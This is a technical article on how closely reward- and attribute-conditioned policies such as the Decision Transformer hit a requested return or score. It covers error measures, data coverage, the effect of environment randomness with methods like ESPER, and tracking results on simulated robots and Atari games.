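# Gap between requested and achieved targets in reward- and attribute-conditioned policies

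## What a conditioned policy is asked for and how its error is measured

A conditioned policy is a machine-learning model that takes a requested score as an input. In a video game or robot simulation, the model chooses actions given the current situation and the total reward it should earn. In text generation, it writes a response given a prompt and, for example, how helpful the response should be. The requested score is the target, the score the behaviour gets is the achieved value, and the gap is the achieved value minus the target. Many papers call the size of this gap "alignment error", where "alignment" refers to how closely the two scores match, not to human values.

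Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, usually aims to earn as much reward as possible rather than to hit a requested target. Most conditioned policies are used for the same purpose. Their builders train them on data of mixed quality and then request a very high score. Whether the same model can produce a middling performance on request is a separate question, and some uses depend on the answer. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. A game studio wants opponents for beginners as well as experts, a crowd simulation needs agents that differ from one another, and an animator who rewards forward speed could get a walk from a low target and a run from a high one. The studio could instead save copies of an agent at several stages of training and use the weaker ones, but it would have to run each copy in the game to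 find out how good it is.

### Training on logged episodes

A conditioned policy often learns offline, meaning from a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying out actions itself. The log is divided into episodes, such as single games, and records the state (the current situation), the action and the resulting reward at each step. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the log, whether one program, a mixture of programs or a person.

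Suppose the log holds a few excellent games and many mediocre ones. A program that copies everything will play mediocre games. The standard remedy is to estimate a value function, usually written Q, which predicts the future return after a given action in a given state, and then pick the action with the highest prediction. Two groups published an alternative in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using rewards as input commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently developed nearly the same method. They observed that even a mediocre game is a good example of how to get a mediocre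 score, so once each episode is labeled with its own return, every episode in the log is a correct example of how to meet some request.

Srivastava and colleagues show the idea in an environment with only three possible episodes. In the starting state, action 1 gives 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only action subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Action 2 gives 1 point and ends the episode at once. The whole policy fits in a small lookup table. A request for 2 points in one step maps to action 1, and a request for 1 point in one step maps to action 2. A request for 1 point in two steps also maps to action 1, because the rewards from the two steps add up to 2 − 1 = 1.

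In a larger log, several actions may fit the same request, and the table becomes a set of proportions: of all the recorded stretches that began in this state and earned this return, what share began with each action? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the result for unlimited data as a reweighting of the behaviour policy:

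P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

Suppose the behaviour policy went left and right equally often at a fork, and 30% of the left-hand episodes and 10% of the right-hand ones ended with a return of exactly 50. A policy with a target of 50 then goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75. The policy favours actions that accompanied a return of 50. The training objective measures how well the model predicts logged actions and does not include the gap between requested and achieved return.

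Real logs rarely contain an exact match for a given state and return, so a neural network fills in the table by generalising from similar cases. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a network can give the target almost no weight and still predict most actions well from the state alone, especially early in training when the data are all alike. Both 2019 groups therefore favoured designs in which the target multiplies the network's internal signals, which makes it harder to ignore than if it were added to the end of the input as one more number.

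A request can also mean either "exactly this much" or "more than this much". The usual training teaches the first meaning. Schmidhuber describes a variant with an extra switch for the second, trained on all past episodes that beat the requested amount. Overshooting is an error only under the first meaning, which every measure below assumes.

### Return-to-go, and the same idea for text

An agent that has to earn 6 points and has already earned 4 should behave differently from one that has earned nothing. The policy's input is therefore usually the return-to-go, the part of the target still to be earned:

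return-to-go at step t = target − rewards received before step t

Here is an invented three-step episode with a target of 6.

| Step | Return-to-go fed to the policy | Reward received | Left to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The achieved value is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 and the gap is −1. The amount left over at the end is always the gap with its sign reversed, so a plot of the return-to-go during an episode shows whether the agent is on course. If this episode were used for training, its labels would be 5, 4 and 1, because each label is the total reward the agent earned from that step onward, regardless of the request. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this bookkeeping to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and most later work on tracking starts from that version.

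The return-conditioned version by Kumar and colleagues draws a target at the start of an episode and does not update it. Srivastava and colleagues object that the policy can then receive combinations of state and target that were absent from its training. In a game that gives 1 point per step, for example, states from late in the game occur in the training data only with small returns-to-go, because little time remains. When the policy is used, it receives those states with the full original target.

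The method is simpler for text. Each response in a collection of prompts and responses is labelled with a score, which may come from human raters or from a reward model, a model trained to score text for overall quality or for one attribute. A language model then learns to write the response given the prompt and the label. A response that raters gave 2 out of 4 for humour becomes a correct example of writing at humour level 2. When the trained model is used, the user picks the label. Chen and colleagues drew a similar parallel between reinforcement learning and text when they described the desired return as a prompt for generation. In a game, the policy can receive rewards along the way and adjust its actions, but a whole response is scored only after the last word, so there is no return-to-go to update. A reward model can also mislabel the training data, which would add another source of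 error.

### Response curves and error measures

The simplest way to show tracking is a response curve, which plots the mean achieved value against the target. Perfect tracking gives the diagonal. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) presents its results this way. The slope of the curve is the rise in achieved value per point of target. Rank order is a weaker property, requiring only that higher targets bring higher achieved values. A policy with a slope of exactly 1 can still be inaccurate, since a curve that runs 20 points above the diagonal throughout also has that slope.

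Error measures directly compare the requested value with the achieved one. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap, so a few large misses count for more. Either measure can use the gap for each episode or the gap between the target and the average of many episodes, and these can give very different results. Suppose the target is 50 and a policy scores 20 and 80 in two episodes. The gaps are −30 and +30, so the mean gap is 0 and the response curve has a point exactly on the diagonal, but the mean absolute error over episodes is 30.

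A short derivation separates the two components. Write z for the target, G for the achieved value in one episode and m for the mean of G over many episodes. Then G − z = (G − m) + (m − z), and squaring gives

(G − z)² = (G − m)² + 2(G − m)(m − z) + (m − z)²

Now average over episodes. The middle term vanishes, because G − m averages to zero and m − z is a constant. What remains is

E[(G − z)²] = (m − z)² + Var(G)

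The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The policy that scores 20 and 80 has a bias of 0 and a variance of 900, so its root mean squared error is 30. A policy that scores 60 every time has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its root mean squared error is 10. Which policy is better depends on the use. A simulation with thousands of agents may need only the right average, but a chess learner who wants an intermediate opponent needs one in every game.

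Published error figures differ in whether returns are averaged across episodes before the error is calculated. Tanaka and colleagues define error per episode, as the expected absolute difference between the target and the return. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use root mean squared error with a single achieved score per target, apparently the mean of 30 episodes. Averaging first removes most of the variance, but the mean of n episodes still has variance Var(G)/n. With a standard deviation of 30 points and 30 episodes, an unbiased policy would still have an error of about 5.5 points.

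The mean return can also miss a policy's response to its target. In TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for each step it survives, Srivastava and colleagues found that higher targets widened the spread of returns instead of raising the mean. They attributed this to the game's randomness and rising difficulty.

### Why correlation is not accuracy

In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained agent a range of target returns in LunarLander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and averaged 100 episodes at each target. Desired and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98. They were testing whether the agent responds to the target or just repeats its best behaviour, and the correlation shows that it responds. The correlation does not measure accuracy, because it would be the same if every achieved return were halved and then raised by 40 points.

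Three invented policies make the point, each with targets of 30, 50 and 70. The third plays two equally likely kinds of episode.

| Policy | Achieved values at targets 30, 50, 70 | Slope | Correlation of means with targets | Mean absolute error, by episode | Root mean squared error, of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half response | 55, 65, 75 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 17.1 |
| No response | 50, 50, 50 | 0 | undefined | 13.3 | 16.3 |
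| Right on average | 0 or 60, 20 or 80, 40 or 100 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The policy that ignores its target has a lower error than the policy whose achieved values correlate perfectly with the requested ones. The policy whose mean achieved values match its targets exactly has the largest per-episode error of the three. An error figure should therefore be reported with a response curve, and the curve should include some indication of spread.

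Kumar and colleagues plotted a heatmap of how often each target occurred with each observed return. They judged the targets and returns "similar enough" but gave no error figure. They drew the targets from the distribution their training procedure maintains, which leans towards the highest returns so far, so the heatmap is better evidence about high requests than low ones.

One trained agent is a small sample. Srivastava and colleagues trained two agents that differed only in random seed on a version of LunarLander that gives reward only at the end of an episode. One agent's returns followed the target closely. The other scored above 200 for most targets and lower only when the target was very low.

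### Scales and the choice of targets

Raw returns mean little to an outsider, so papers rescale them. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets, sets 0 at the average return of an agent that acts at random and 100 at the return of an expert:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as −280.18 and 12,135. An error of one normalised point is therefore about 124 units of raw return.

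The D4RL scale is the same for every dataset from one robot, however narrow the dataset's range of returns. Tanaka and colleagues thought this made datasets hard to compare and built their own scale, with 0 at the smallest target they use for a dataset and 100 at the largest. If a HalfCheetah dataset's targets run from 4,000 to 5,500, a miss of 300 units is 20 points on their scale and 2.4 points on D4RL's. Errors reported on the two scales therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

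The choice of targets matters as much. Consider a policy that ignores the request and always scores 50. With seven targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, its mean absolute error is 28.6 and its root mean squared error is 33.3. With a very fine grid over the same range, these fall to 25 and 28.9. With seven targets spread evenly from 40 to 60, the mean absolute error is only 5.7, so the policy looks precise even though it still ignores the request. When targets span 0 to 100, an error in the high twenties may therefore mean that the target has no effect.

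### What "in-distribution" can mean

An in-distribution target, in the plain sense, lies within the range of scores in the training data. Tanaka and colleagues use roughly this definition. They cut off the bottom and top 5% of the returns in a dataset and space seven targets evenly across the remaining range. Because the spacing depends on the values of the returns and not on how many episodes have them, a target can be well inside the range and still have hardly any examples nearby.

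D4RL's standard "medium-expert" dataset, as Chen and colleagues describe it, combines a million steps from an expert policy with a million from a policy about a third as good. A requested return halfway between those of the two policies is within the dataset's range but may match almost nothing in it. Tanaka and colleagues found that some older models gave the same return whatever the target, and they suspect that these models overfit to the returns where the data are concentrated. Overfitting would fit this pattern, but they did not vary the concentration separately to test it.

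A stricter definition of "in-distribution" depends on how much data there is at the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues formalise this as return coverage, the probability that the behaviour policy earns the requested return from a given starting state. Their guarantees for conditioned policies require this probability to stay above some minimum, and they weaken as that minimum shrinks. A target at the centre of the range is in-distribution by the first definition, but barely so by this one if its coverage is one in ten thousand.

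The range of test targets can also be wider than the range of returns in the data. The "medium" datasets come from a policy with roughly a third of the expert's score, so a target of 80 on the D4RL scale is far above that policy's usual return. Yang and Zhang sweep their targets from the minimum to the maximum D4RL return in raw steps of 100. On such datasets, their error figure appears to combine targets within the range of the data with targets beyond it.

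Coverage can also shift during training. Srivastava and colleagues used an algorithm that collects its own data and keeps only the best episodes so far, so low returns drop out of the training set as the agent improves. They warned that the agent might then fail to follow low targets. Their LunarLander agent with the 0.98 correlation still followed low targets, apparently because of what it had learned early in training.

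A target can also start inside the range and leave it during an episode. If an agent with a target of 200 loses 40 points in its first steps, its return-to-go rises to 240, which may be more than it can earn from any state in the game. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, where many steps carry a penalty, and capped the return-to-go at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

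## Why targets that depend on chance are missed, in gambling, Connect Four and 2048

More data can help where examples are sparse, but it doesn't make outcomes less random. When luck affects the return, a conditioned policy can miss a target well within the range of its data, even after perfect training on unlimited data.

### What perfect training produces

In training, the model gives each possible action a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action in the log. Take all the log entries that share one state and one return, and let q(a) be the fraction of them in which the agent took action a. If the model's probabilities are p(a), the average loss over these entries is

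−Σ q(a) log p(a)

which is smallest when p(a) = q(a) for every action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore ends up reproducing the fractions in the log. These are the proportions in the reweighting formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which multiplies each action's share under the behaviour policy by its chance of leading to exactly the target. That chance covers everything that happens later, including the behaviour policy's own choices and any randomness in the environment. The formula only compares actions with one another. Suppose two actions are equally common in the log, and one earns the target 2% of the time and the other 1%. The policy takes the first action two-thirds of the time, and in a one-step game it hits the target about once in 60 attempts.

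In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, this doesn't cause missed targets. After each action, the policy subtracts the reward from the target and applies the formula to the remainder. It chooses only actions after which the remainder occurs in the log, so the remainder can always be reached. At the last step, it chooses only actions whose reward equals the remainder, so the episode ends on target.

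### A gamble worth refusing

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a one-step game to show what goes wrong when results are random. Two of the game's three actions are gambles that lose on average, and the third always pays 1. The log comes from a player who picks each action equally often.

| Action | Share of the log | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Average reward | Share of the policy at target 1 |
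|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1/3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Second gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

With a target of 1, an agent should always take the safe action, which is guaranteed to pay 1. But half the plays of the second gamble also pay 1, so the log contains one winning gamble for every two safe plays. The policy therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, a gap of −1.17. The losing plays of the second gamble have a different label, so they don't lower the policy's probability of gambling when the target is 1. A larger log would only make the estimates of the same action probabilities more precise.

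The policy earns exactly 1 point in five out of six episodes and loses about 6 points in the other, a pattern the average doesn't show. Judged by how often it hits the target, the policy would rate fairly well.

Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps from this game. Its best average was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs, and a simpler network averaged −0.05. Both figures are compatible with −0.17. If each run's average comes from 100 test episodes, as their settings suggest, chance alone would give that average a standard deviation of about 0.26.

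### When asking for success helps

A policy can miss its target and still improve on its data. The gambler's log averages −2.17, and the policy scored 2 points higher. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows how much improvement to expect when every episode ends in either success or failure and the policy copies the successful ones.

The one-step case is easy to derive. Write w for an action's chance of success and E[w] for its average under the behaviour policy. The conditioned policy takes each action in proportion to its old share times w, so its own success rate is

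E[w²] / E[w] = E[w] + Var(w) / E[w]

The second term is never negative, so conditioning on success cannot lower the success rate. The term is large only if the actions' success rates differ a lot. In Russo's example, two slot machines succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and each is used equally often in the log. Conditioning on a target of 1 (success) raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always using the better machine would raise it to 50.5%. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success cannot lower the success rate in longer episodes either.

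This guarantee does not extend to a request for a high numerical return. Russo considers 100 slot machines with rewards between 0 and 1, and defines success as a reward above some threshold. One machine averages 0.9 and stays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and near 1. Conditioning on success favours the good machine at moderately high thresholds but the volatile machines at very high ones. For a threshold of 0.99, the good machine succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6.4%. A reward above 0.99 is well within the range of the data, yet asking for one gives a lower average reward than the average in the logged data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes how requesting a high return in random environments selects actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average.

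### How little randomness the guarantee allows

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall when an environment is almost deterministic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, so no return can exceed H. Their Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

- Return coverage: the target's coverage is at least α from every starting state.
- Near determinism: every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
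- Consistency: the target follows the usual return-to-go bookkeeping.

With unlimited data, the policy then satisfies

target − mean achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The factor εH² arises because the chance that anything unusual happens over H steps is at most εH, and an unusual event can reduce the score by at most H points. The 1/α comes from selecting episodes that reach the target. If 5% of logged episodes reach the target and 1% of all episodes do so through luck, then a fifth of the examples that the policy copies depend on luck. That fraction can be larger when the target is rarer.

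The condition on ε is very strict. The shortfall can never exceed H, so the bound is informative only if ε(1/α + 2)H is below 1. For episodes of 1,000 steps and coverage of 0.05, 1/α + 2 is 22, so ε has to be below 1/22,000, or about one surprise in every 22 episodes. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 5% of the maximum return, ε has to be below 1/440,000, or about one surprise in every 440 episodes.

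Coverage of 0.05 is also optimistic, because hardly any two episodes in a simulation with real-valued rewards have exactly the same return. The theorem then applies only after returns are rounded, and it does not cover how a network generalises from neighbouring values.

The bound describes the worst case, and many noisy environments will be kinder. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with three one-step games that no much better general bound is possible. With ε set to 0.01, the games work as follows:

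1. The only action pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The log contains returns of 1, so the target is in-distribution, but a policy with that target averages 0.01. No policy could do better.
2. Two actions are equally common in the log. One always pays 0.99, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.01. With a target of 1, the policy always takes the second action and averages 0.01. Lowering the target to 0.99 solves the problem.
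3. A good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 but makes up only 1% of the log. A bad one pays 1 with probability 0.01 and makes up the other 99%. Both account for the same number of wins, so the policy with a target of 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in the log is 0, so no choice of target leads to the good action.

As written, the inequality limits shortfall but not overshoot. Suppose the only action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, and the target is 0. The policy averages 0.99, so the left-hand side is −0.99 and the inequality holds trivially. Brandfonbrener and colleagues wanted to know when conditioning finds the best policy, so overshoot did not concern them. Their proof does seem to cover it, though, because it limits the probability that an episode's return differs from the target in either direction. The resulting limit on overshoot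 would be just as loose.

### Targets that are too rare to learn

Real logs are finite. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound how far a policy trained on N examples can fall below the policy that unlimited data would give. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

(C/α) × H² × [√c × (log(|Π|/δ)/N)^(1/4) + √e]

|Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and e is the error that the best of them would still have. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The constant c limits how much the model's log-probabilities can vary, and C limits how much more often the conditioned policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. The coverage α now has to hold at every state, with the return-to-go as the target, and not just at the start.

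The fourth root makes progress slow. Halving the first term in the brackets takes 16 times as much data. Halving the coverage doubles the whole bound, so offsetting that through the first term also takes 16 times as much data. The shortfall due to luck comes on top, because this bound compares the trained policy only with its own ideal version. (Yang and Zhang later use a version without C and α to argue that their method narrows the gap.)

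Coverage can be tiny even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game in which the first move leads to one of two branches. On the good branch, an action worth 1 point can be repeated until time runs out, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the repeatable action is worth half a point and the behaviour policy chooses it 50% of the time. Scoring k points requires choosing the action k times on the good branch and 2k times on the poor one, so the chances are proportional to 0.1^k and 0.25^k. With a target of 3, about 94% of the matching episodes in the log took the poor branch, and the conditioned policy takes it just as often.

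Only a target above H/2 leads to the good branch, because the poor branch cannot yield that much. But the behaviour policy gets any such return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), or one episode in ten billion for a 20-step game. A method that learns a value function needs only examples of the individual moves to calculate that the good branch yields more.

The example is less damaging for tracking a target than for maximising reward. With enough data, the policy with a target of 3 earns exactly 3 on either branch. A target of 15 is the problem because no realistic log will contain it, even though it is possible in the game and has nonzero probability under the behaviour policy.

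They also tested the effect in a simulation of a point moving across a plane towards a goal region. Movement was deterministic in both versions of the task, and the logged behaviour was a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When the reward rose smoothly near the goal, return-conditioned policies did well. In the other version, each step in the goal gave a reward of +1 and each step in a surrounding ring gave −1. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare in the log, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one.

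### Which targets a policy can always meet

Paster and colleagues ask which targets a policy can meet in every episode. Their framework allows a target to be any property of an episode, such as its return, its final state or a label. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole episode. If a target occurs in the log at all, the policy meets it every time if and only if, at every step,

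P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, target reached)

In other words, the environment has to behave the same way in the episodes that reached the target as it does in general. The second gamble doesn't meet this condition, because it pays 1 half the time overall but every time in the episodes with a return of 1.

The proof uses the fact that an episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Selecting the logged episodes that reached the target can change both sets of probabilities. The policy copies the changed probabilities of the choices, but when it acts, the environment responds with its usual probabilities. As Russo puts it, the policy "cannot re-create the luck". If the selection leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged, each episode is as likely under the policy as it is among the logged episodes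 that reached the target.

The requirement to remember the whole episode corrects an earlier version of the theorem, which allowed policies that see only the current state. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample to that version with no randomness in it. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the log contains all four sequences equally often. One label covers the sequences 00 and 11, and another covers 01 and 10. Under the first label, each choice is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A policy that follows this label but cannot remember its first choice therefore produces 01 or 10 in half its episodes.

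Yang and colleagues prove that forgetful policies still earn the correct average return as long as rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. If each choice of 1 in the counterexample earns a point, logged episodes under the first label earn 0 or 2. The forgetful policy earns 0, 1 or 2, but the mean is 1 in both cases. Paster and colleagues accepted the correction and reported that forgetful policies work well in practice.

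### ESPER's three phases

A return often fails the test because it depends on both skill and luck. Paster and colleagues therefore replace the return in each training label with an average that luck should not affect. Their method, ESPER ("environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), has three phases.

The first phase sorts episodes into clusters. A recurrent network, which processes sequences step by step, gives each episode a cluster label. A second network uses the label to help predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. The clustering network learns labels that make actions easier to predict and next states harder to predict. If a label reveals a chance outcome, the third network's predictions improve, and the clustering network adjusts its labels to prevent that. Putting every episode in one cluster would also hide chance outcomes, but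 the label would then be useless for predicting actions. In the gambling game, the ideal result is one cluster per action.

In the second phase, ESPER estimates the average return of each cluster. For the gambling game, the averages are −5, −2.5 and 1, so a win and a loss on the second gamble now both have the label −2.5.

The third phase trains a Decision Transformer as usual, but with the cluster averages in place of the returns. Only the safe action has the label 1, so the policy always takes it when the target is 1.

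In a deterministic environment, the next state is fully predictable without the label, so keeping information about luck out of the label doesn't restrict the clusters. Ideally, each episode then gets its own cluster, and ESPER becomes an ordinary return-conditioned policy.

### What ESPER achieved

The other two test games are harder. In the Connect Four experiment, the agent moves first and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponent plays perfectly, except that it misses the best move 20% of the time when that move is in the rightmost column. Half the logged games come from a nearly optimal player that can force a win. The other half come from an exploiter that drops every piece in the rightmost column and wins only if the opponent fails to block.

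2048 is a puzzle in which a player slides and merges numbered tiles while new tiles appear at random. In the simplified version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The log has 5 million steps from a mixture of a trained expert and a random player.

Paster and colleagues report the best average each method reached. The maximum is 1 in all three games. Conservative Q-Learning, the comparison method, learns a value function and takes no target.

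| Game | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

These figures measure peak performance. Paster and colleagues plot how closely results track targets but give no error figure. ESPER's average results follow its targets from −5 to 1 in the gambling game and from about 30% to 80% wins in 2048. In Connect Four, it can win or lose on request. The return-conditioned policy's curves are much further from the diagonal, where results equal targets.

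Paster and colleagues also varied the amount of data in one experiment from 5% of the log to all 5 million steps. ESPER moved closer to its targets as the data grew, but the return-conditioned policy did not improve. On their project page, they conclude that scale alone cannot solve the problem, which is what the reweighting formula predicts. In a separate test, they trained ESPER on the gambling game with several different settings. The versions whose labels leaked more information about the next state performed worse, as the theorem would suggest.

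The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is in doubt. Paster and colleagues list it as 0.8 in their main table, which would mean 90% wins if there were no draws, but they write in the text that the return-conditioned agent cannot average more than 0.2, or about 60% wins. The text may describe a simpler network without a transformer, since that version scores 0.24 in their appendix, but they do not explain the difference.

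The reweighting formula gives a rough check. Suppose the strong player always wins, and the exploiter wins 20% of its games and loses the rest. The exploiter then has 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6 of all wins. A policy that copied the winners in these proportions would average 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.73, which is much closer to 0.8 than to 0.2. If the lower figure is correct, something besides luck probably hurt the policy. At a target of 1, the gap is either about −0.2 or about −0.8, so Connect Four is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The 2048 result, where the two networks scored 0.57 and 0.56, doesn't have this problem.

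### A different request

ESPER also changes the meaning of the target. In 2048, a target of 1 means "win this game" for a Decision Transformer, whereas a target of 0.8 means "play like agents that win 80% of their games" for ESPER. The highest label ESPER learned was apparently around 0.8, so a target of 1 is outside its training range.

Part of the improvement in tracking comes from this change. If each method did best at its highest in-distribution target, the Decision Transformer achieved 0.57 against a target of 1, a gap of −0.43, while ESPER achieved its target of about 0.81. Better play accounts for 0.24 of the difference in gaps and the lower target for 0.19. The lower target is still useful to someone who needs to know what the policy will achieve. But the comparison of response curves is not entirely fair, because the Decision Transformer was trained only on the labels 0 and 1, so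 its results for targets in between show how it interpolates.

A policy that matches the target on average can also be far from it in a single game, because each game can end only in 0 or 1. At a target of 0.6, a policy that wins exactly 60% of its games has no gap on average, but its root mean squared error over individual episodes is 0.49. A policy that always wins misses the target on average but has a lower root mean squared error, 0.4.

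Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER's clustering may fail without a reasonably good model of the environment's responses. They also note that its competing networks are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that different runs can produce different clusters. They chose the number of clusters and the balance between the two training goals with a grid search for each game. Someone who has only a log and cannot test the policy would need another way to choose these settings.

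### Other ways to remove luck

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER hides information about the next state but not about random rewards. They also object that it gives the same label to two very different ways of playing if their average return is the same, so the policy blends them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions directly on a learned code for what happens later in the episode. The code may contain information about the agent's future actions, but training penalises any information about the next reward or state that the history and current action do not already provide.

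A separate network estimates the average return for each code. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if the log reflects the real environment, training is perfect and the code contains no information about chance outcomes. To use the method, they draw many codes, estimate the return for each and choose the code with the highest estimate. A user could instead choose the code whose estimate is closest to a target. The same theorem would apply, but they did not test this use.

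The Dichotomy of Control experiments therefore measure only performance. In the game with a good action that is rare in the log, the return-conditioned policy was equally likely to choose either action at every setting, as the formula predicts, and Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. In FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed about equally with nearly expert data. With poor data, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain copying, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

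A high return in the log may also be luck if the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) labels each action with its expected value against the opponent's best reply. In the paper's main example, one action leads to a payoff of 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1 if the opponent replies well, so its label is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The other two actions always give 8. An earlier method allowed for a strong opponent but not for chance, so it overvalued the first action because of the rare 15. In a plot of worst-case return against target for this game, the new method has the highest return at large targets. Tang and colleagues tested it only on five small synthetic games, and they aimed for a high return rather than one that matched the target.

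Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the consistency assumption instead. At each step, their policy conditions on the highest return recorded in the log from the current state, rather than on what remains of the original target. This lets it combine the best parts of different episodes, and they prove that in theory it does at least as well as any policy that conditions on the remaining target. But the user no longer sets a target, so cannot control the return.

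None of these problems arises in a deterministic environment. Russo notes that text generation is deterministic in this sense, because each new word is added to the words before it. Chance could still affect the scores if raters gave the same response different marks. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard tests for return-conditioned policies, simulated robots and Atari games, are also deterministic or nearly so. Chance can therefore explain little of the gap on those tests.

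## Decision Transformers on simulated robots and Atari games

The Decision Transformer often misses its targets on simulated robots and Atari games. Chance has little effect in these tasks, so the misses must come mainly from the data, the training objective or the network.

### How a Decision Transformer picks an action

Chen and colleagues present an episode to the model as one long sequence of tokens, the units that a transformer processes:

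R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the time step. The input holds only the last K steps, where K was 30 for most of the Atari games, 50 for Pong and 20 in later robot tests.

The transformer then mixes information between tokens through attention. The new vector for token i is a weighted sum:

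zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The weights are never negative, they add up to 1, and later tokens get a weight of 0. With K = 20, the current state's weights are spread over 59 tokens: 20 returns-to-go, 20 states and 19 actions. After several such layers, the model predicts the next action from the vector at the current state's position.

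The loss depends on the type of action. Atari games have a short list of joystick moves, and the model learns a probability for each. Robots take continuous motor commands, so the loss is the squared difference between the predicted command and the logged one. Minimizing squared error trains the model to predict the average of the matching examples. If half of them push a joint with a force of −1 and half with +1, the model outputs 0, which may appear nowhere in the log. In a deterministic environment, a policy that picks among logged actions in the right proportions meets its target exactly, but a policy that averages them may miss it.

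When the policy is run, the target serves only as the first return-to-go. It can therefore affect an action only through the return tokens and the policy's earlier responses to them.

### The response curves of 2021

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range on four Atari games and four robot tasks, and plotted the average return achieved for each target. They described targets and returns as "highly correlated" on every task. For Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker (a two-legged robot), they reported an almost perfect match. They did not give a number for the gap between target and return.

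The robot plots all use "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything an agent experienced while training from scratch to a medium level, so they cover many levels of skill. The Atari data, 500,000 steps from another agent's training, are similarly mixed. The plots therefore show tracking under favourable conditions and don't show what happens when all the data come from one policy.

### Seven targets per dataset

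Tanaka and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) measured the gap on a wider set of tasks. Their 12 robot tasks paired each of four robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant) with a medium, a medium-replay and a medium-expert dataset. They also used the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest.

The seven targets for each dataset lie between the bottom 5% and top 5% of returns, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model was trained three times with different random seeds and run for 100 episodes per target on the simulated robots and 10 on Atari, so the Atari averages are noisier. A policy that ignores its target has a mean absolute error of at least 28.6.

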